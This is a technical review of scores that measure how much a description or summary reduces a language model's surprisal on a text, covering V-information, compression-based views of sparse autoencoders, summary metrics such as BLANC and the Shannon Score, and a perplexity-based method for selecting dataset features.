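Real language models don't follow Bayes's rule exactly when they read a description. Rewording a description without changing its meaning, or reordering the features in a list, can change a prompted model's predictions, though neither would affect a coherent model. A prompted model can also predict a text worse after a true description, for instance because descriptions of that kind usually come before texts in another style. The −log₂ q ceiling is therefore a guide to what the score tends to reward, and a measured saving can be above or below it.

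Savings can exceed the ceiling because a model may fail to detect a pattern that it could use if told about it. Suppose each letter in a text is shifted three places along the alphabet. An ideal reader would detect the shift after a few words, so being told in advance would save only a few bits. A weak model might never detect it, so the statement "each letter is shifted by three" could keep saving bits through the whole text.

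To estimate how far a model departs from the rule, a researcher can have it write a few thousand texts from the comparison prompt and use the share that have the feature as an estimate of q. If the share is 10%, a coherent model would save about 3.3 bits on each real text that clearly has the feature. A measured saving of 12 bits would mean that the description affects the model's predictions in some way beyond indicating that the feature is present. This check is less practical for very rare features, since a feature with a q of 0.1% would appear in only about three of 3,000 texts.

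### Usable information

The bits saved depend on how well a particular model can use a description. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. By Shannon's definition, these messages carry a lot of information about the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are almost useless to anyone who can't.

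Their alternative, V-information, measures what a limited set of predictors can get out of an input. V stands for this set, such as all the versions of one neural network that training could produce. If X is the input and Y is what the predictors have to guess, then

$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_V(Y \mid X)$$

Here H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest average surprisal that any predictor in the set can reach without the input, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest with the input. If the set contains every possible function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. With a smaller set, processing the input can increase V-information. For example, decrypting a message adds no Shannon information, but it makes the information usable. A description can help a scorer model in the same way, by stating something the model could have inferred with more computation.

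*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) defines pointwise V-information, a version of V-information for single cases. It is the log-probability of the right answer from a model trained with the input, minus the log-probability of that answer from a model trained without the input. If the input is a description and the answer is the text, this has the same form as bits saved. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls V-information "observer-relative", a term that also applies to the description score.

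The choice of model matters more on some datasets than on others. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared the pointwise values that different models gave to the same examples. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation between models was above 0.80. On a dataset about whether sentences are grammatical, it was between 0.40 and 0.65. These models were all predicting short labels, so the figures don't show how well two scorer models would agree on whole texts. But they suggest that agreement on one dataset is weak evidence of agreement on another.

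V-information differs from the description score in that extra information can never make the best average prediction worse. Xu and colleagues guarantee this by requiring the set of predictors to include one that ignores the input, and training can find that predictor. The description score uses a scorer model with fixed weights, which can't be trained to ignore a confusing description, so such a description can raise the model's average surprisal over a whole dataset.

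Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly*, came closer to the description score by replacing training with two prompts. One prompt shows the model a few solved examples with their inputs, and the other shows only the answers. They tested models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters on seven datasets. When they changed the examples in the prompts, the correlation between the new and old values averaged 0.55, with a median of 0.71. When they changed the number of examples, the average was 0.44 and the median 0.74.

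Lu and colleagues conclude that the values are fairly consistent, but the correlation was below 0.3 in 23% of the comparisons between sets of examples and in 30% of those between numbers of examples. They also found no significant difference in the average value between sets of examples. However, two prompts can give the same average while ranking the individual cases very differently, and the ranking is what matters when choosing between descriptions. It would be sensible to repeat the scoring with several prompts and trust only the differences that persist.

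### Description length for sparse autoencoders

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) applies the minimum description length principle to the internal features of a neural network. It treats a sparse autoencoder as a way to send the network's activations in a message. The message contains which features are active and how strongly, along with the decoder, the part of the autoencoder that turns these values back into an approximation of the original activations. The best autoencoder is the one that gives the shortest message while keeping the approximation accurate enough.

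Researchers usually prefer sparse autoencoders in which few internal features are active at a time, on the assumption that these are easier to interpret. Taken to the extreme, this favors a huge dictionary with one entry for every activation pattern in the data. Only one entry would ever be active, but the dictionary would amount to a copy of the dataset. Description length counters this because it takes more bits to say which entry is active when the dictionary is larger. For each token that the network processes, the active features cost at most about

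$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits, where L₀ is the number of active features, D is the size of the dictionary and B is the number of bits for the strength of each active feature.

For one autoencoder trained on GPT-2, with 65 of its 25,000 features active and 7 bits for each strength, this gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending GPT-2's 768 activations directly at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. The comparison somewhat favors the autoencoder, because it recovers only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the direct method loses nothing except through rounding.

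The paper also gives 13,993 bits for the extreme dictionary with a single active entry, which seems to be a mistake. The formula adds 7 bits for the strength to about 1,999 bits for naming the entry, for a total of about 2,006. Multiplying the two numbers instead gives the published figure. The autoencoder still has the shortest message, but its advantage over the extreme dictionary is much smaller than the paper claims.

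These figures exclude the decoder, which the sender has to transmit once. With 25,000 entries of 768 numbers each, at 8 bits per number, the decoder would take about 154 million bits. The autoencoder saves about 3,970 bits per token compared with the direct method, so it would offset the decoder's size after about 39,000 tokens. This is the same kind of calculation as for the wording of a feature, but on a much larger scale.

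Ayonrinde and colleagues trained autoencoders on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, using different dictionary sizes and numbers of active features. They compared the autoencoders that reproduced the test images with the same mean squared error, 0.0150. They rounded the strengths to about 5 bits each, which changed the error by about 0.0001, and then calculated the length of each message from how often each value occurred.

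The autoencoders with many active features had small dictionaries, and their features looked like dots or small pieces of digits. Those with very few active features needed large dictionaries, and their features looked like whole digits copied from the dataset. The shortest message came from an autoencoder between these extremes, whose features looked like pen strokes that could be part of several digits. Strokes are a sensible way to describe handwriting, so the result supports the idea that short descriptions can also be meaningful. However, the evidence comes from one simple dataset and depends on how the features looked to the researchers, who didn't test whether other people found them easier to understand.

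Description length can also determine when to use a third feature for the combination of two concepts. Suppose A and B each occur in 10% of cases, independently of each other. Encoding them as two features takes 0.94 bits per case. Replacing these with "only A", "only B" and "both" lowers the average number of active features from 0.20 to 0.19 but increases the description length to 0.95 bits. If A and B occur together in 8% of cases, the three-feature version takes only 0.69 bits, so it is better. Minimising only the number of active features would favour three features in both situations.

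Related concepts can take fewer bits to describe if one is recorded only when another applies. Ayonrinde and colleagues use the example of "animal" and "bird", where the sender needs to say whether something is a bird only if it is an animal. If half of all cases are animals and half of the animals are birds, this takes 1.5 bits per case, compared with 1.62 for separate features for birds and other animals. A list of features for a dataset could save bits in the same way by recording whether a text "discusses a novel" only if it is a book review.

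Their method, however, measures the bits needed to send a network's activations within a permitted error, while the description score measures the bits needed to send a text exactly. Their method also doesn't involve a scorer model that reads English, and an internal feature can take few bits to send even if nobody can say what it means. They acknowledge that someone would still have to put each feature into words. They try to make this easier by requiring that each feature can be understood separately, so that the explanation of several features together is the sum of their individual explanations.

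### Conciseness and other kinds of simplicity

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) list description length, which they call conciseness, among the explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They distinguish it from two other kinds of simplicity: parsimony, the number of things an explanation refers to, and Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that could produce the explanation.

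Limiting the number of features enforces parsimony but not conciseness, because a 60-token feature that combines five properties counts the same as a 5-token feature with one. A limit on total bits would also count the extra words. Conciseness also depends on background knowledge, which here means the knowledge already in the language model. "Is a review of a book" is a short description only for a reader who knows what book reviews are like.

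Ayonrinde and Jaburi also use a trade-off that closely matches the two-part code. They call an explanation hard to vary if no small change to it would increase the log-probability of the data minus the explanation's complexity. If complexity means length in bits, this means that no small change would shorten the combined length of the explanation and the data. For a set of book reviews, changing "is a review of a book" to "is a review of a book or a lamp" would not shorten the combined length, because it adds words and makes the prediction less specific.

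The 2025 paper credits the switch from sparsity to description length with solving three problems for sparse autoencoders: unwanted splitting of features, the choice of dictionary size and the lack of a unique explanation. This claim seems too strong, because Ayonrinde is an author of both papers and the evidence in the 2024 paper consists mainly of small worked examples and the experiment on handwritten digits. The 2025 paper itself says that the right measure of simplicity for explanations of neural networks is still an open question.

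## What did earlier work on summaries find with the same score?

A summary describes a single document. Long before Bravansky and colleagues applied the idea to features, researchers scored summaries by how well they help someone reconstruct the document. Experts have also rated many of these summaries, so this work shows how far the score agrees with human judgement.

Researchers usually judge a summary by comparing it with a reference summary written by a person. ROUGE, the most widely used family of measures, counts the words and phrases the two share, and ROUGE-1 counts single words. A good summary can score badly just because it uses different words from the reference. *A Comparative Study of Quality Evaluation Methods for Text Summarization* (2024) also reports that references are often unavailable or too generic. A reconstruction score needs only the document and the summary.

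### A guessing game with people

Hovy and Lin (1998), in *Automated Text Summarization and the Summarist System*, proposed a version of the Shannon game in which people guess a document letter by letter. One group reads the document beforehand, another reads only the summary, and a third reads nothing. Nobody may look back at what they have read. The first and third groups provide the best and worst reference scores, and a summary is better the closer its readers' score is to that of the group that read the document.

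The trial used graduate students and two 300-word newspaper articles. Students who had read the article made 11 wrong guesses on average, those who had read a summary made about 150, and those who had read nothing made more than 1,100. Some students in the last group had not finished after three hours.

The game clearly separated a summary from no summary, but whether it could separate good summaries from mediocre ones was less clear. In a second test, at a 1997 symposium, people did equally well with the full text, a human abstract and an automatic extract. Hovy and Lin thought that test was too small for firm conclusions, and a much larger one would have taken far too long.

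### BLANC and masked words

By 2020, language models could take over the guessing. *Fill in the BLANC* (Vasilyev, Dharnidharka and Bohannon, 2020) used BERT, a model Google released in 2018. BERT fills in masked words using the text on both sides of the gap, rather than predicting the next word.

Their method takes one sentence of the document at a time and masks every sixth word, leaving out words of fewer than four letters. It then shifts the starting point and repeats until BERT has had to guess all the longer words. BERT makes each guess twice, once with the summary in front of the sentence and once with a row of full stops of the same length. The score is the difference in accuracy:

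$$\mathrm{BLANC} = \frac{S_{01} - S_{10}}{S_{\text{total}}}$$

S₀₁ is the number of words BERT gets right only with the summary, S₁₀ is the number it gets right only with the full stops, and S_total is the number of guesses in each condition. If BERT gets 15 words out of 100 right only with the summary and 5 only with the full stops, the score is 0.10. Most summaries score between 0.05 and 0.20, according to *Sensitivity of BLANC to human-scored qualities of text summaries* (2020).

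The full stops serve as a placebo description of the same length as the summary. Vasilyev and colleagues found that changing the filler made almost no difference. They also noticed that a summary reveals the hidden words BERT has to predict if it copies the sentence containing them. They suggested skipping such sentences, but did so only when comparing real summaries with sets of randomly chosen sentences from the document. The real summaries almost always scored higher.

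Ten annotators rated 555 machine-written summaries of news articles on a five-point scale. BLANC and ROUGE each agreed with the average rating at least as well as about three of the ten annotators agreed with their colleagues. On a larger set of 855 summaries, a much simpler measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, correlated slightly better with the human ratings than BLANC did (0.28 versus 0.22). It compares how often each word occurs in the summary and in the document, ignoring word order.

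### Information Difference and the Shannon Score

BLANC counts only whether the model's first choice is right. A summary that raises the probability of the correct word from 1% to 30% saves about 4.9 bits, but it doesn't improve the BLANC score if another word is still more likely. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) makes a similar distinction between Shannon's original game and language modelling. The players tried to name the right character, while a language model estimates probabilities. Shannon used the players' guesses only to put bounds on the entropy of English.

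Egan, Vasilyev and Bohannon (2022), in *Play the Shannon Game With Language Models*, replaced correct guesses with probabilities. They used the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. They called the fall in the document's surprisal the Information Difference:

$$\mathrm{ID}(D,S) = I(D) - I(D \mid S)$$

I(D) is the surprisal of document D on its own, and I(D | S) is its surprisal with summary S in front of it. This is the same calculation as bits saved, with the summary as the description and nothing in the comparison prompt. The Shannon Score divides the result by the saving from putting the document itself in front:

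$$s(D,S) = \frac{I(D) - I(D \mid S)}{I(D) - I(D \mid D)}$$

The score is 0 for a summary that doesn't help and 1 for one that helps as much as the document. Hovy and Lin had proposed this scale. GPT-2 took about 13 seconds per summary.

The paper's example uses an extract from a news article about Varvara, a gray whale that swam nearly 14,000 miles from Russia to Mexico and back, a record for a mammal. The good summary reports the record swim in one sentence. The poor one is a grammatical but nonsensical sentence, made mostly of words from the article, that begins "The round humpback has told CNN mammals that Baja was".

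| Text in front of the article | Surprisal of the article | Information Difference | Shannon Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 580 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor summary | 540 | 40 | 0.08 |
| Good summary | 482 | 98 | 0.19 |
| The article itself | 52 | 528 | 1 |

The paper doesn't give the base of its logarithms. Egan and colleagues ran GPT-2 with Hugging Face's Transformers library, and Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* uses natural logarithms. The figures are probably in nats, then, which would mean the good summary saves about 141 bits, at about 1.44 bits per nat. The Shannon Score is the same in either unit.

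The good summary made words it contains, such as "gray" and "Varvara", easier to predict, along with related words it doesn't contain, such as "Pacific" and "journey". The poor summary may have helped with "CNN" but not with "mammal" or "website", which it uses in a confusing way. It gives no correct information about the whale, but it still saved 41% as much as the good summary. Some of that saving might come from having any English text in front of the article, and the comparison had no placebo to test this.

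Egan and colleagues also tested 100 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, each with three summaries: its original human-written summary, the same summary with its words shuffled, and a summary of a different article. The original summary scored highest for every article. The shuffled summary generally scored second, so the right words help even in random order, though less than they do in sentences.

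None of the human summaries had a Shannon Score above 0.4. Applying the same formula to the wrong guesses from 1998 gives the summaries from that year a score of about 0.87. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a count of wrong guesses is not a surprisal and the 1998 summaries were whole paragraphs about very short articles.

### Agreement with expert ratings

The main test used SummEval, a collection of 1,700 summaries that 17 systems produced for 100 news articles. Three experts rated each summary for coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Egan and colleagues averaged each system's ratings and scores, then compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of systems and −1 if they disagree on every pair.

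| Measure | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information Difference | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Shannon Score | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Gain in GPT-2's accuracy | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| BLANC | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| chrF | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Length of the summary | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
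| Average length of copied passages | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

Seventeen systems form 136 pairs. Information Difference ordered 113 of them the same way as the experts' relevance ratings, and ROUGE-1 ordered 96 the same way. For coherence, the counts were 100 and 85. Only Information Difference and the Shannon Score were among the five best measures on all four qualities.

Using probabilities explains only part of the improvement over BLANC. In the third row, GPT-2 does the predicting, but the score counts only correct guesses, as BLANC does. For relevance, changing the model and prediction task raises the correlation from 0.26 to 0.56, and using probabilities instead of correct guesses raises it to 0.66. The pattern for coherence is the same.

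The advantage over measures that use references is also smaller than the comparison with ROUGE-1 suggests. chrF, which compares short sequences of characters with those in a reference, ordered 108 pairs correctly for relevance, only five fewer than Information Difference. ROUGE's results depend on the quality of the references. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) gives the example of XSum, another news dataset, which uses each article's first sentence as the reference, and 54% of these references leave out key information.

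Liu, Jia and Zhu (2022), in *Reference-free Summarization Evaluation via Semantic Correlation and Compression Ratio*, repeated the SummEval test with 16 systems and got similar correlations for the Shannon Score (0.38 for coherence and 0.58 for relevance). But ROUGE-1's correlation with consistency was only 0.10, compared with 0.53 in the earlier paper. The difference may be due to the set of systems or the way they calculated ROUGE, but it shows that a ranking of so few systems can be unstable.

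Results on older data were weaker. The Document Understanding Conferences of 2001 and 2002 had people judge how much of a reference summary's content each system's summaries covered. Information Difference correlated with these judgements at 0.30 and 0.48, neither statistically significant, while ROUGE-1 correlated at above 0.9. ROUGE has an advantage because the judges also worked from the reference. The Jensen–Shannon divergence doesn't have that advantage but still did better than Information Difference in both years, at 0.45 and 0.54.

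All these correlations describe averages over many articles, and agreement on single summaries can be much lower. *Evaluation measures*, the documentation for the BLANC software, reports that on SummEval, BLANC's rank correlation with the experts' consistency ratings was 0.71 to 0.81 across system averages but only 0.17 to 0.21 across single summaries, depending on the model. Ranking systems well is therefore weak evidence that a score can pick the better of two summaries of one article. Like a system's average, a feature's score is taken over many texts, so it should be more reliable than the score of a single summary, although a rare feature has fewer texts to average over.

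### Long summaries and copied phrases

Across the 1,700 single summaries, Information Difference had a correlation of 0.54 with summary length. The correlation with length was only 0.06 for the experts' coherence ratings and 0.21 for their relevance ratings. Some correlation is reasonable because a longer summary can contain more of the document's information, but the score was much more strongly correlated with length than the experts' ratings were.

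Length doesn't explain the main result, however. Ranking the systems by length alone gives a correlation of 0.16 with the experts' relevance ratings, compared with 0.66 for Information Difference.

Copying is harder to rule out as an explanation. Information Difference had a correlation of 0.46 with the average length of the passages that a summary copied from the article, compared with 0.20 for both coherence and relevance. The experts' consistency ratings also correlated with this length, at 0.40, probably because a system that copies sentences makes fewer factual errors. In the ranking of systems, the length of copied passages predicts consistency as well as Information Difference does (0.65 and 0.63). Much of the score's agreement with the experts on consistency could therefore come from detecting copied text.

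The Shannon Score is also biased against summaries that are short relative to their document. It measures a share of the document's information, so a 50-word summary tends to score lower on a long article than on a short one. Its correlation with the degree of compression was −0.61, compared with −0.09 for Information Difference.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a short article about Chipotle, a restaurant chain that was starting deliveries through an app. A good summary a quarter as long as the article had a Shannon Score of 0.20, while a near-copy 70% as long as the article scored 0.62. Replacing one of the good summary's facts with a wrong one left its score at 0.20.

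To penalise length, they combined the score with the share of the document that the summary leaves out:

$$s^{*} = \frac{2s(1-c)}{s + (1-c)}$$

Here c is the length of the summary divided by the length of the document. This improved agreement with the experts on SummEval, but in the paper's own example the near-copy still scores higher than the good summary, 0.40 to 0.32. If s is replaced with a score that also compares the pattern of token probabilities with and without the summary, the good summary scores only slightly higher than the near-copy, 0.32 to 0.31.

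The near-copy would score lower under a two-part code. Its sentences would take about as many bits to send in the summary as they save in the document, so the net saving would be almost zero.

### More context and larger models

GPT-2 can read only 1,024 tokens at once, so Egan and colleagues scored each sentence of a document separately. When the model processed the second sentence of the whale article, only the summary could indicate that the article was about a whale. The summary could therefore improve the model's predictions more than if the model had read the article from the beginning.

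Giving the model the preceding sentence as well lowered Information Difference's correlation with relevance from 0.66 to 0.54 and with coherence from 0.47 to 0.35, while its correlation with consistency rose slightly. Adding up to three more sentences changed little. The extra context lowered the document's surprisal more without the summary than with it, so the summary reduced surprisal by less. The same should happen when a researcher scores a feature on a whole text.

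Scores from larger versions of GPT-2 didn't match the experts' judgments any better. The correlation with relevance was 0.66 for the smallest version (124 million parameters) and 0.59 for the largest (about 1.6 billion). Larger models predicted the documents better both with and without a summary, by about the same amount, so the summary didn't help them more than it helped smaller models.

The model's training data may matter more than its size. The original GPT, from 2018, is almost as large as the smallest GPT-2, but its correlation with relevance was only 0.21. Egan and colleagues suspect this is because its training data, which consisted of books, was less diverse. XLNet, which is the same size as the original GPT, reached 0.68. The Llama model that Paulo and colleagues used as a scorer is about 45 times as large as the largest GPT-2, so the finding that larger models did no better may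 not hold for models that large.

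## Can the score pick out the features that matter in a dataset?

Describing a dataset is harder than ranking a few summaries of one document, because a researcher has to choose a short list from thousands of candidate features, each of which may apply to only some of the texts. Bravansky and colleagues tested the reconstruction score on this task, using texts that already had class labels, such as the type of product in a review. Their method did not use the labels, but the first ten features it selected distinguished the classes better than ten random features from the same pool on all three datasets.

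### Building the pool of candidates

GPT-4o writes the candidate features by listing what sets each text apart from five random others. The prompt limits each feature to ten words and suggests looking at content, structure, tone, length and vocabulary, among other things. Because GPT-4o is prompted for differences, it is unlikely to propose a property that the whole dataset shares.

GPT-4o may also overlook features that identify a whole class. It describes each text by comparing it with five others, and if any of those share the text's class, it may look for something narrower. In a dataset with five equally large classes, there is only about a one-in-three chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) that none of them do. With 500 texts, however, the class is still an obvious answer in about 160 comparisons, so it has many chances to enter the pool.

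To remove repeats, the method turns each feature into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups similar embeddings with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. It makes as many clusters as there are texts and keeps one random feature from each, so 2,500 candidates for 500 texts become 500. Some repeats remain, and the final 50 features for one set of chatbot replies include both "is longer and more detailed" and "is longer and more comprehensive".

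GPT-4o then marks whether each remaining feature is true of each text. At ten features per request, marking 500 features on 500 texts takes 25,000 requests, compared with 500 for writing the candidates. The number of clusters grows with the number of texts, so doubling the dataset to 1,000 texts quadruples the marking requests to 100,000. For a much larger dataset, a researcher would have to use a sample or limit the number of clusters. Finally, the method drops features that are true of fewer than 5% of the texts.

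### Adding one feature at a time

In each round, the method adds the candidate that most lowers Llama 3.1 8B's mean perplexity, given the features already on the list. It stops when it reaches a preset number of features (50 in most of the experiments) or when no candidate lowers perplexity further.

An invented example with three candidates shows why the order can change between rounds:

| Candidate | Mean perplexity in round 1 | Mean perplexity in round 2 |
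|---|---|---|
| No new feature | 20.0 | 19.2 |
| Is a review of a book | 19.2 | Already selected |
| Discusses a novel | 19.4 | 19.1 |
| Complains about delivery | 19.7 | 18.9 |

"Discusses a novel" ranks second in the first round, but most of its benefit disappears once the model's input identifies the text as a book review. "Complains about delivery" adds new information, so the method selects it next.

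This is a greedy search, which takes the best option at each step and never reverses a choice. There are about 10⁶⁹ ways to choose 50 features from 500, but a greedy search tests only 23,775 lists. It can miss two features that help only in combination, and it keeps an early choice even if later ones make it redundant. Bravansky and colleagues acknowledge that the method can get stuck on a list that isn't the best, and suggest comparing several runs.

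The signs in the paper's pseudocode, Algorithm 1, are reversed. They would be correct for a log-likelihood, which rises as predictions improve, so they may be left over from an earlier version. As printed, the algorithm accepts only features that raise perplexity, so if every candidate lowered perplexity, it would stop in the first round and return an empty list.

The search is feasible because the method reuses the stored probabilities for texts that a candidate doesn't apply to. If candidates apply to 15% of the texts on average, a round with 500 candidates and 500 texts takes 37,500 runs of the model instead of 250,000. At 300 tokens per text, the model processes about 11 million tokens, plus the prompts.

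The method can also reuse results from one round to the next. Suppose it has just selected a feature that is true of 15% of the texts. For the other 85%, each remaining candidate's prompt is unchanged, so only about 5,600 pairs of candidate and text need a new run. Under these assumptions, 50 rounds would take about 310,000 runs, instead of the 12.5 million needed to recalculate every pair.

### Testing the features against hidden labels

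The test used three public labelled collections. DBpedia contains texts from Wikipedia with their categories, the New York Times corpus contains articles with human-reviewed subject tags, and the Amazon collection contains reviews with product categories such as books, fashion and beauty. From each collection, Bravansky and colleagues built three separate datasets of 500 texts, with 100 from each of five classes. They ran the method without the labels and reported averages over the three datasets.

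Their main measure was how well the features predict a text's class. They trained logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives each feature a weight, on the yes-or-no marks for four-fifths of the texts and tested it on the rest, repeating this until each text had been tested once. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. They call the classifier's accuracy "reconstruction accuracy", but it doesn't measure how well the language model predicts the text.

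They applied the same measure to features from earlier stages of the method and to features that GPT-4o wrote when they asked it directly:

| Dataset and number of features | Random picks from GPT-4o's proposals | Random picks from the filtered pool | Features selected by perplexity | GPT-4o asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia, 10 | 89.6% | 84.9% | 98.6% | 94.8% |
| DBpedia, 20 | 91.6% | 96.1% | 99.1% | 98.0% |
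| DBpedia, 50 | 94.8% | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| New York Times, 10 | 56.1% | 63.3% | 73.1% | 54.7% |
| New York Times, 20 | 66.8% | 74.9% | 85.1% | 62.7% |
| New York Times, 50 | 73.6% | 84.7% | 86.5% | 73.1% |
| Amazon, 10 | 44.6% | 44.5% | 62.8% | 59.0% |
| Amazon, 20 | 47.0% | 58.1% | 73.5% | 62.9% |
| Amazon, 50 | 56.1% | 68.9% | 76.8% | 73.6% |

### Does the score beat random picks?

The most informative test of the score compares the features selected by perplexity with random picks from the filtered pool. Both lists use the same candidates, marks and classifier, so they differ only in how the method chose the features. With ten features, selecting by perplexity raised accuracy over random picks by 13.7 percentage points on DBpedia, 9.8 on the New York Times and 18.3 on Amazon.

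Random feature selection can be hard to beat. *Worse than Random* (2026) compared it with eight methods that select features without labels, using numerical data such as gene measurements and images. It found that neither the established methods nor the recent ones reliably do better than chance. A method for language features could easily have failed in the same way, for example by selecting quirks of wording unrelated to any class.

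The advantage of selected features over random ones is largest for short lists. With 50 features, it shrinks to 0.7 points on DBpedia and 1.8 on the New York Times, although it is still 7.9 on Amazon. A random list of 50 will usually include something about each class by luck. Ten selected features did as well as 50 random ones on DBpedia, and 20 did at least as well on the other two datasets. Selection is therefore useful even where the final accuracy is almost the same, because a person who wants to understand a dataset would much rather read ten or 20 statements than 50.

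A second measure, class coverage, gives a similar result. It takes each class's strongest correlation with any feature and averages these correlations over the five classes. For example, a feature that is true of 80 of the 100 texts in a class and of 20 texts outside it has a correlation of 0.75 with that class. With ten features, the score raised class coverage from 0.67 to 0.89 on DBpedia, from 0.43 to 0.53 on the New York Times and from 0.24 to 0.48 on Amazon.

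The paper also reports that all its measures improve with more features. For class coverage this is unavoidable, because adding a feature can't lower the highest correlation on the list.

The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction. The paper doesn't report how much the results varied between the three datasets from each collection, and ten random features can do well or badly by chance. On DBpedia, ten random features from the filtered pool did worse than ten from the unfiltered proposals (84.9% compared with 89.6%), but with 20 features the filtered pool did better. The ten-feature result also contradicts the paper's statement that each stage improves the results. Testing hundreds of random lists would show how often they do as well as the list chosen by score, and it would take little compute because it requires only the existing marks and a simple classifier.

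But the selected features had better accuracy and class coverage at all three list lengths on all three datasets. These comparisons aren't independent, because the longer lists contain the shorter ones, but such a consistent result is unlikely to be luck.

### Asking GPT-4o for the features directly

A much simpler method is to show a model some of the texts and ask it what they have in common. Bravansky and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 random texts and asked for 50 features related to their topics. Mentioning topics gave GPT-4o a hint that the full method didn't have, because the hidden labels were mostly topics.

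With ten features, direct prompting reached 94.8% on DBpedia, 54.7% on the New York Times and 59.0% on Amazon. The full method beat it by 3.8, 18.4 and 3.8 points. On DBpedia and Amazon, prompting did much better than random picks from the filtered pool, so the earlier stages would not have been worth running there without the score. With 50 features on DBpedia, prompting did slightly better than the full method.

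This comparison is weaker evidence about the score itself, because GPT-4o saw 100 texts in a single request, while the full method compared each of 500 texts with others and then used thousands of requests to mark features. The results of prompting also depend heavily on the wording. A second prompt that didn't mention topics did worse on DBpedia (86.3%) and Amazon (47.3%) but better on the New York Times (58.3%). The paper presents the topic prompt as the stronger of the two, which is true for only two of the three datasets. On the New York Times, even the better prompt was 14.8 points behind the full method.

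The models in this test date from 2024. A newer model could probably read all 500 texts at once and write a better list, so the results for direct prompting are the most likely to be out of date. Better models could also improve the candidate features and their marks, which would help both random picks and selected features.

It also took fewer of the selected features to approach their best results. They came within 5% of their highest accuracy after an average of 5 features on DBpedia (versus 11 for the prompted features), 18 on the New York Times (versus 37) and about 21 on Amazon (versus 30). For class coverage, the paper reports that prompting needs 2.5 times as many features, but the ratios in its table average about 2.1.

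### Telling classes apart without naming them

A feature can help identify a class without having the same meaning as the class. For example, "reports a final score" would pick out many sports articles, but a reader would have to work out that the class is sport. Bravansky and colleagues checked for this by asking Claude Haiku 3.5, a small Anthropic model, whether each class had the same meaning as any selected feature.

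The results were much weaker than those for accuracy. The table gives the average number of classes, out of five, that had a matching feature:

| Dataset | 10 features selected by perplexity | 50 features selected by perplexity | 50 random picks from the filtered pool | 50 features from GPT-4o asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 2.0 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| New York Times | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
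| Amazon | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

On the New York Times dataset, ten selected features predicted the class 73.1% of the time, although none of them named a class. Even 50 features named fewer than one of the five classes on average.

The test may be part of the problem, because the question was whether the class and the feature "share the same meaning". A strict judge could say no to "is a review of a book" and "Books", since the first is a statement about a text and the second is a category. GPT-4o's topic features also matched fewer than one DBpedia class on average, although they predicted the class almost perfectly. Having people judge a sample of the pairs would help check whether the test is too strict.

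The method also doesn't favor features that name a class over features that are good clues to it. "Reports a final score" might save more bits than "is about sport" because it makes the words that follow easier to predict. A researcher who wants a list of categories would therefore have to read the selected features alongside the texts they apply to and name the categories.

### Predicting which replies people prefer

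In a second study, the hidden information was which of two replies a person preferred. Bravansky and colleagues used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of chatbot replies, and SHP, a collection of people's replies on Reddit. They selected 50 features from 1,000 preferred replies in each collection. A GPT-4 model then rated replies from 1 to 10 on each feature, and the researchers trained a linear model to predict preferences from these ratings.

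The comparison set was 14 features that Go and colleagues (2024) wrote by hand for the same purpose, such as whether a reply is factually correct, specific enough and easy to understand. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Features | Accuracy on HH-RLHF | Accuracy on SHP |
|---|---|---|
| 14 expert features | 68.9% | 65.9% |
| First 5 selected features | 63.6% | 61.9% |
| First 14 selected features | 65.5% | 65.8% |
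| All 50 selected features | 68.1% | 67.9% |

When both lists had 14 features, the selected list almost matched the experts' list on SHP but was 3.4 points behind on HH-RLHF. With 50 features, the selected list was 2 points ahead on SHP and still slightly behind on HH-RLHF. Some of the 50 were so generic that their ratings hardly varied, and the researchers left these out of the linear models.

The selected features' performance is notable because the method used only preferred replies. It could not compare them with rejected replies, so it could only select features that help predict what preferred replies say. The linear model's weights later determined whether each feature counted for or against a reply. On HH-RLHF, "includes educational content" had the largest positive weight and "implies a misunderstanding" had the largest negative one. The method had selected both because they made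 some of the preferred replies easier to predict.

The score may tend to overlook factual accuracy, which is on the experts' list. Whether a reply is correct matters to the person who asked, but it may have little effect on the wording, since a wrong date takes about as many bits as the right one if the model hasn't learned the correct date. None of the 50 features for either collection is about factual accuracy. GPT-4o may also never have proposed such a feature, because it wasn't asked to check any facts.

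Higher accuracy didn't always lead to better choices among new replies. In another test, a small language model wrote several replies to each question, the preference model picked the best one, and GPT-4 Turbo compared it with a random one of the others. On SHP, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the chosen reply 68.5% of the time when the preference model used 14 selected features, but only 55% when it used all 50 and 56.2% when it used the expert features. On HH-RLHF, all the results were between 80% and 83%.

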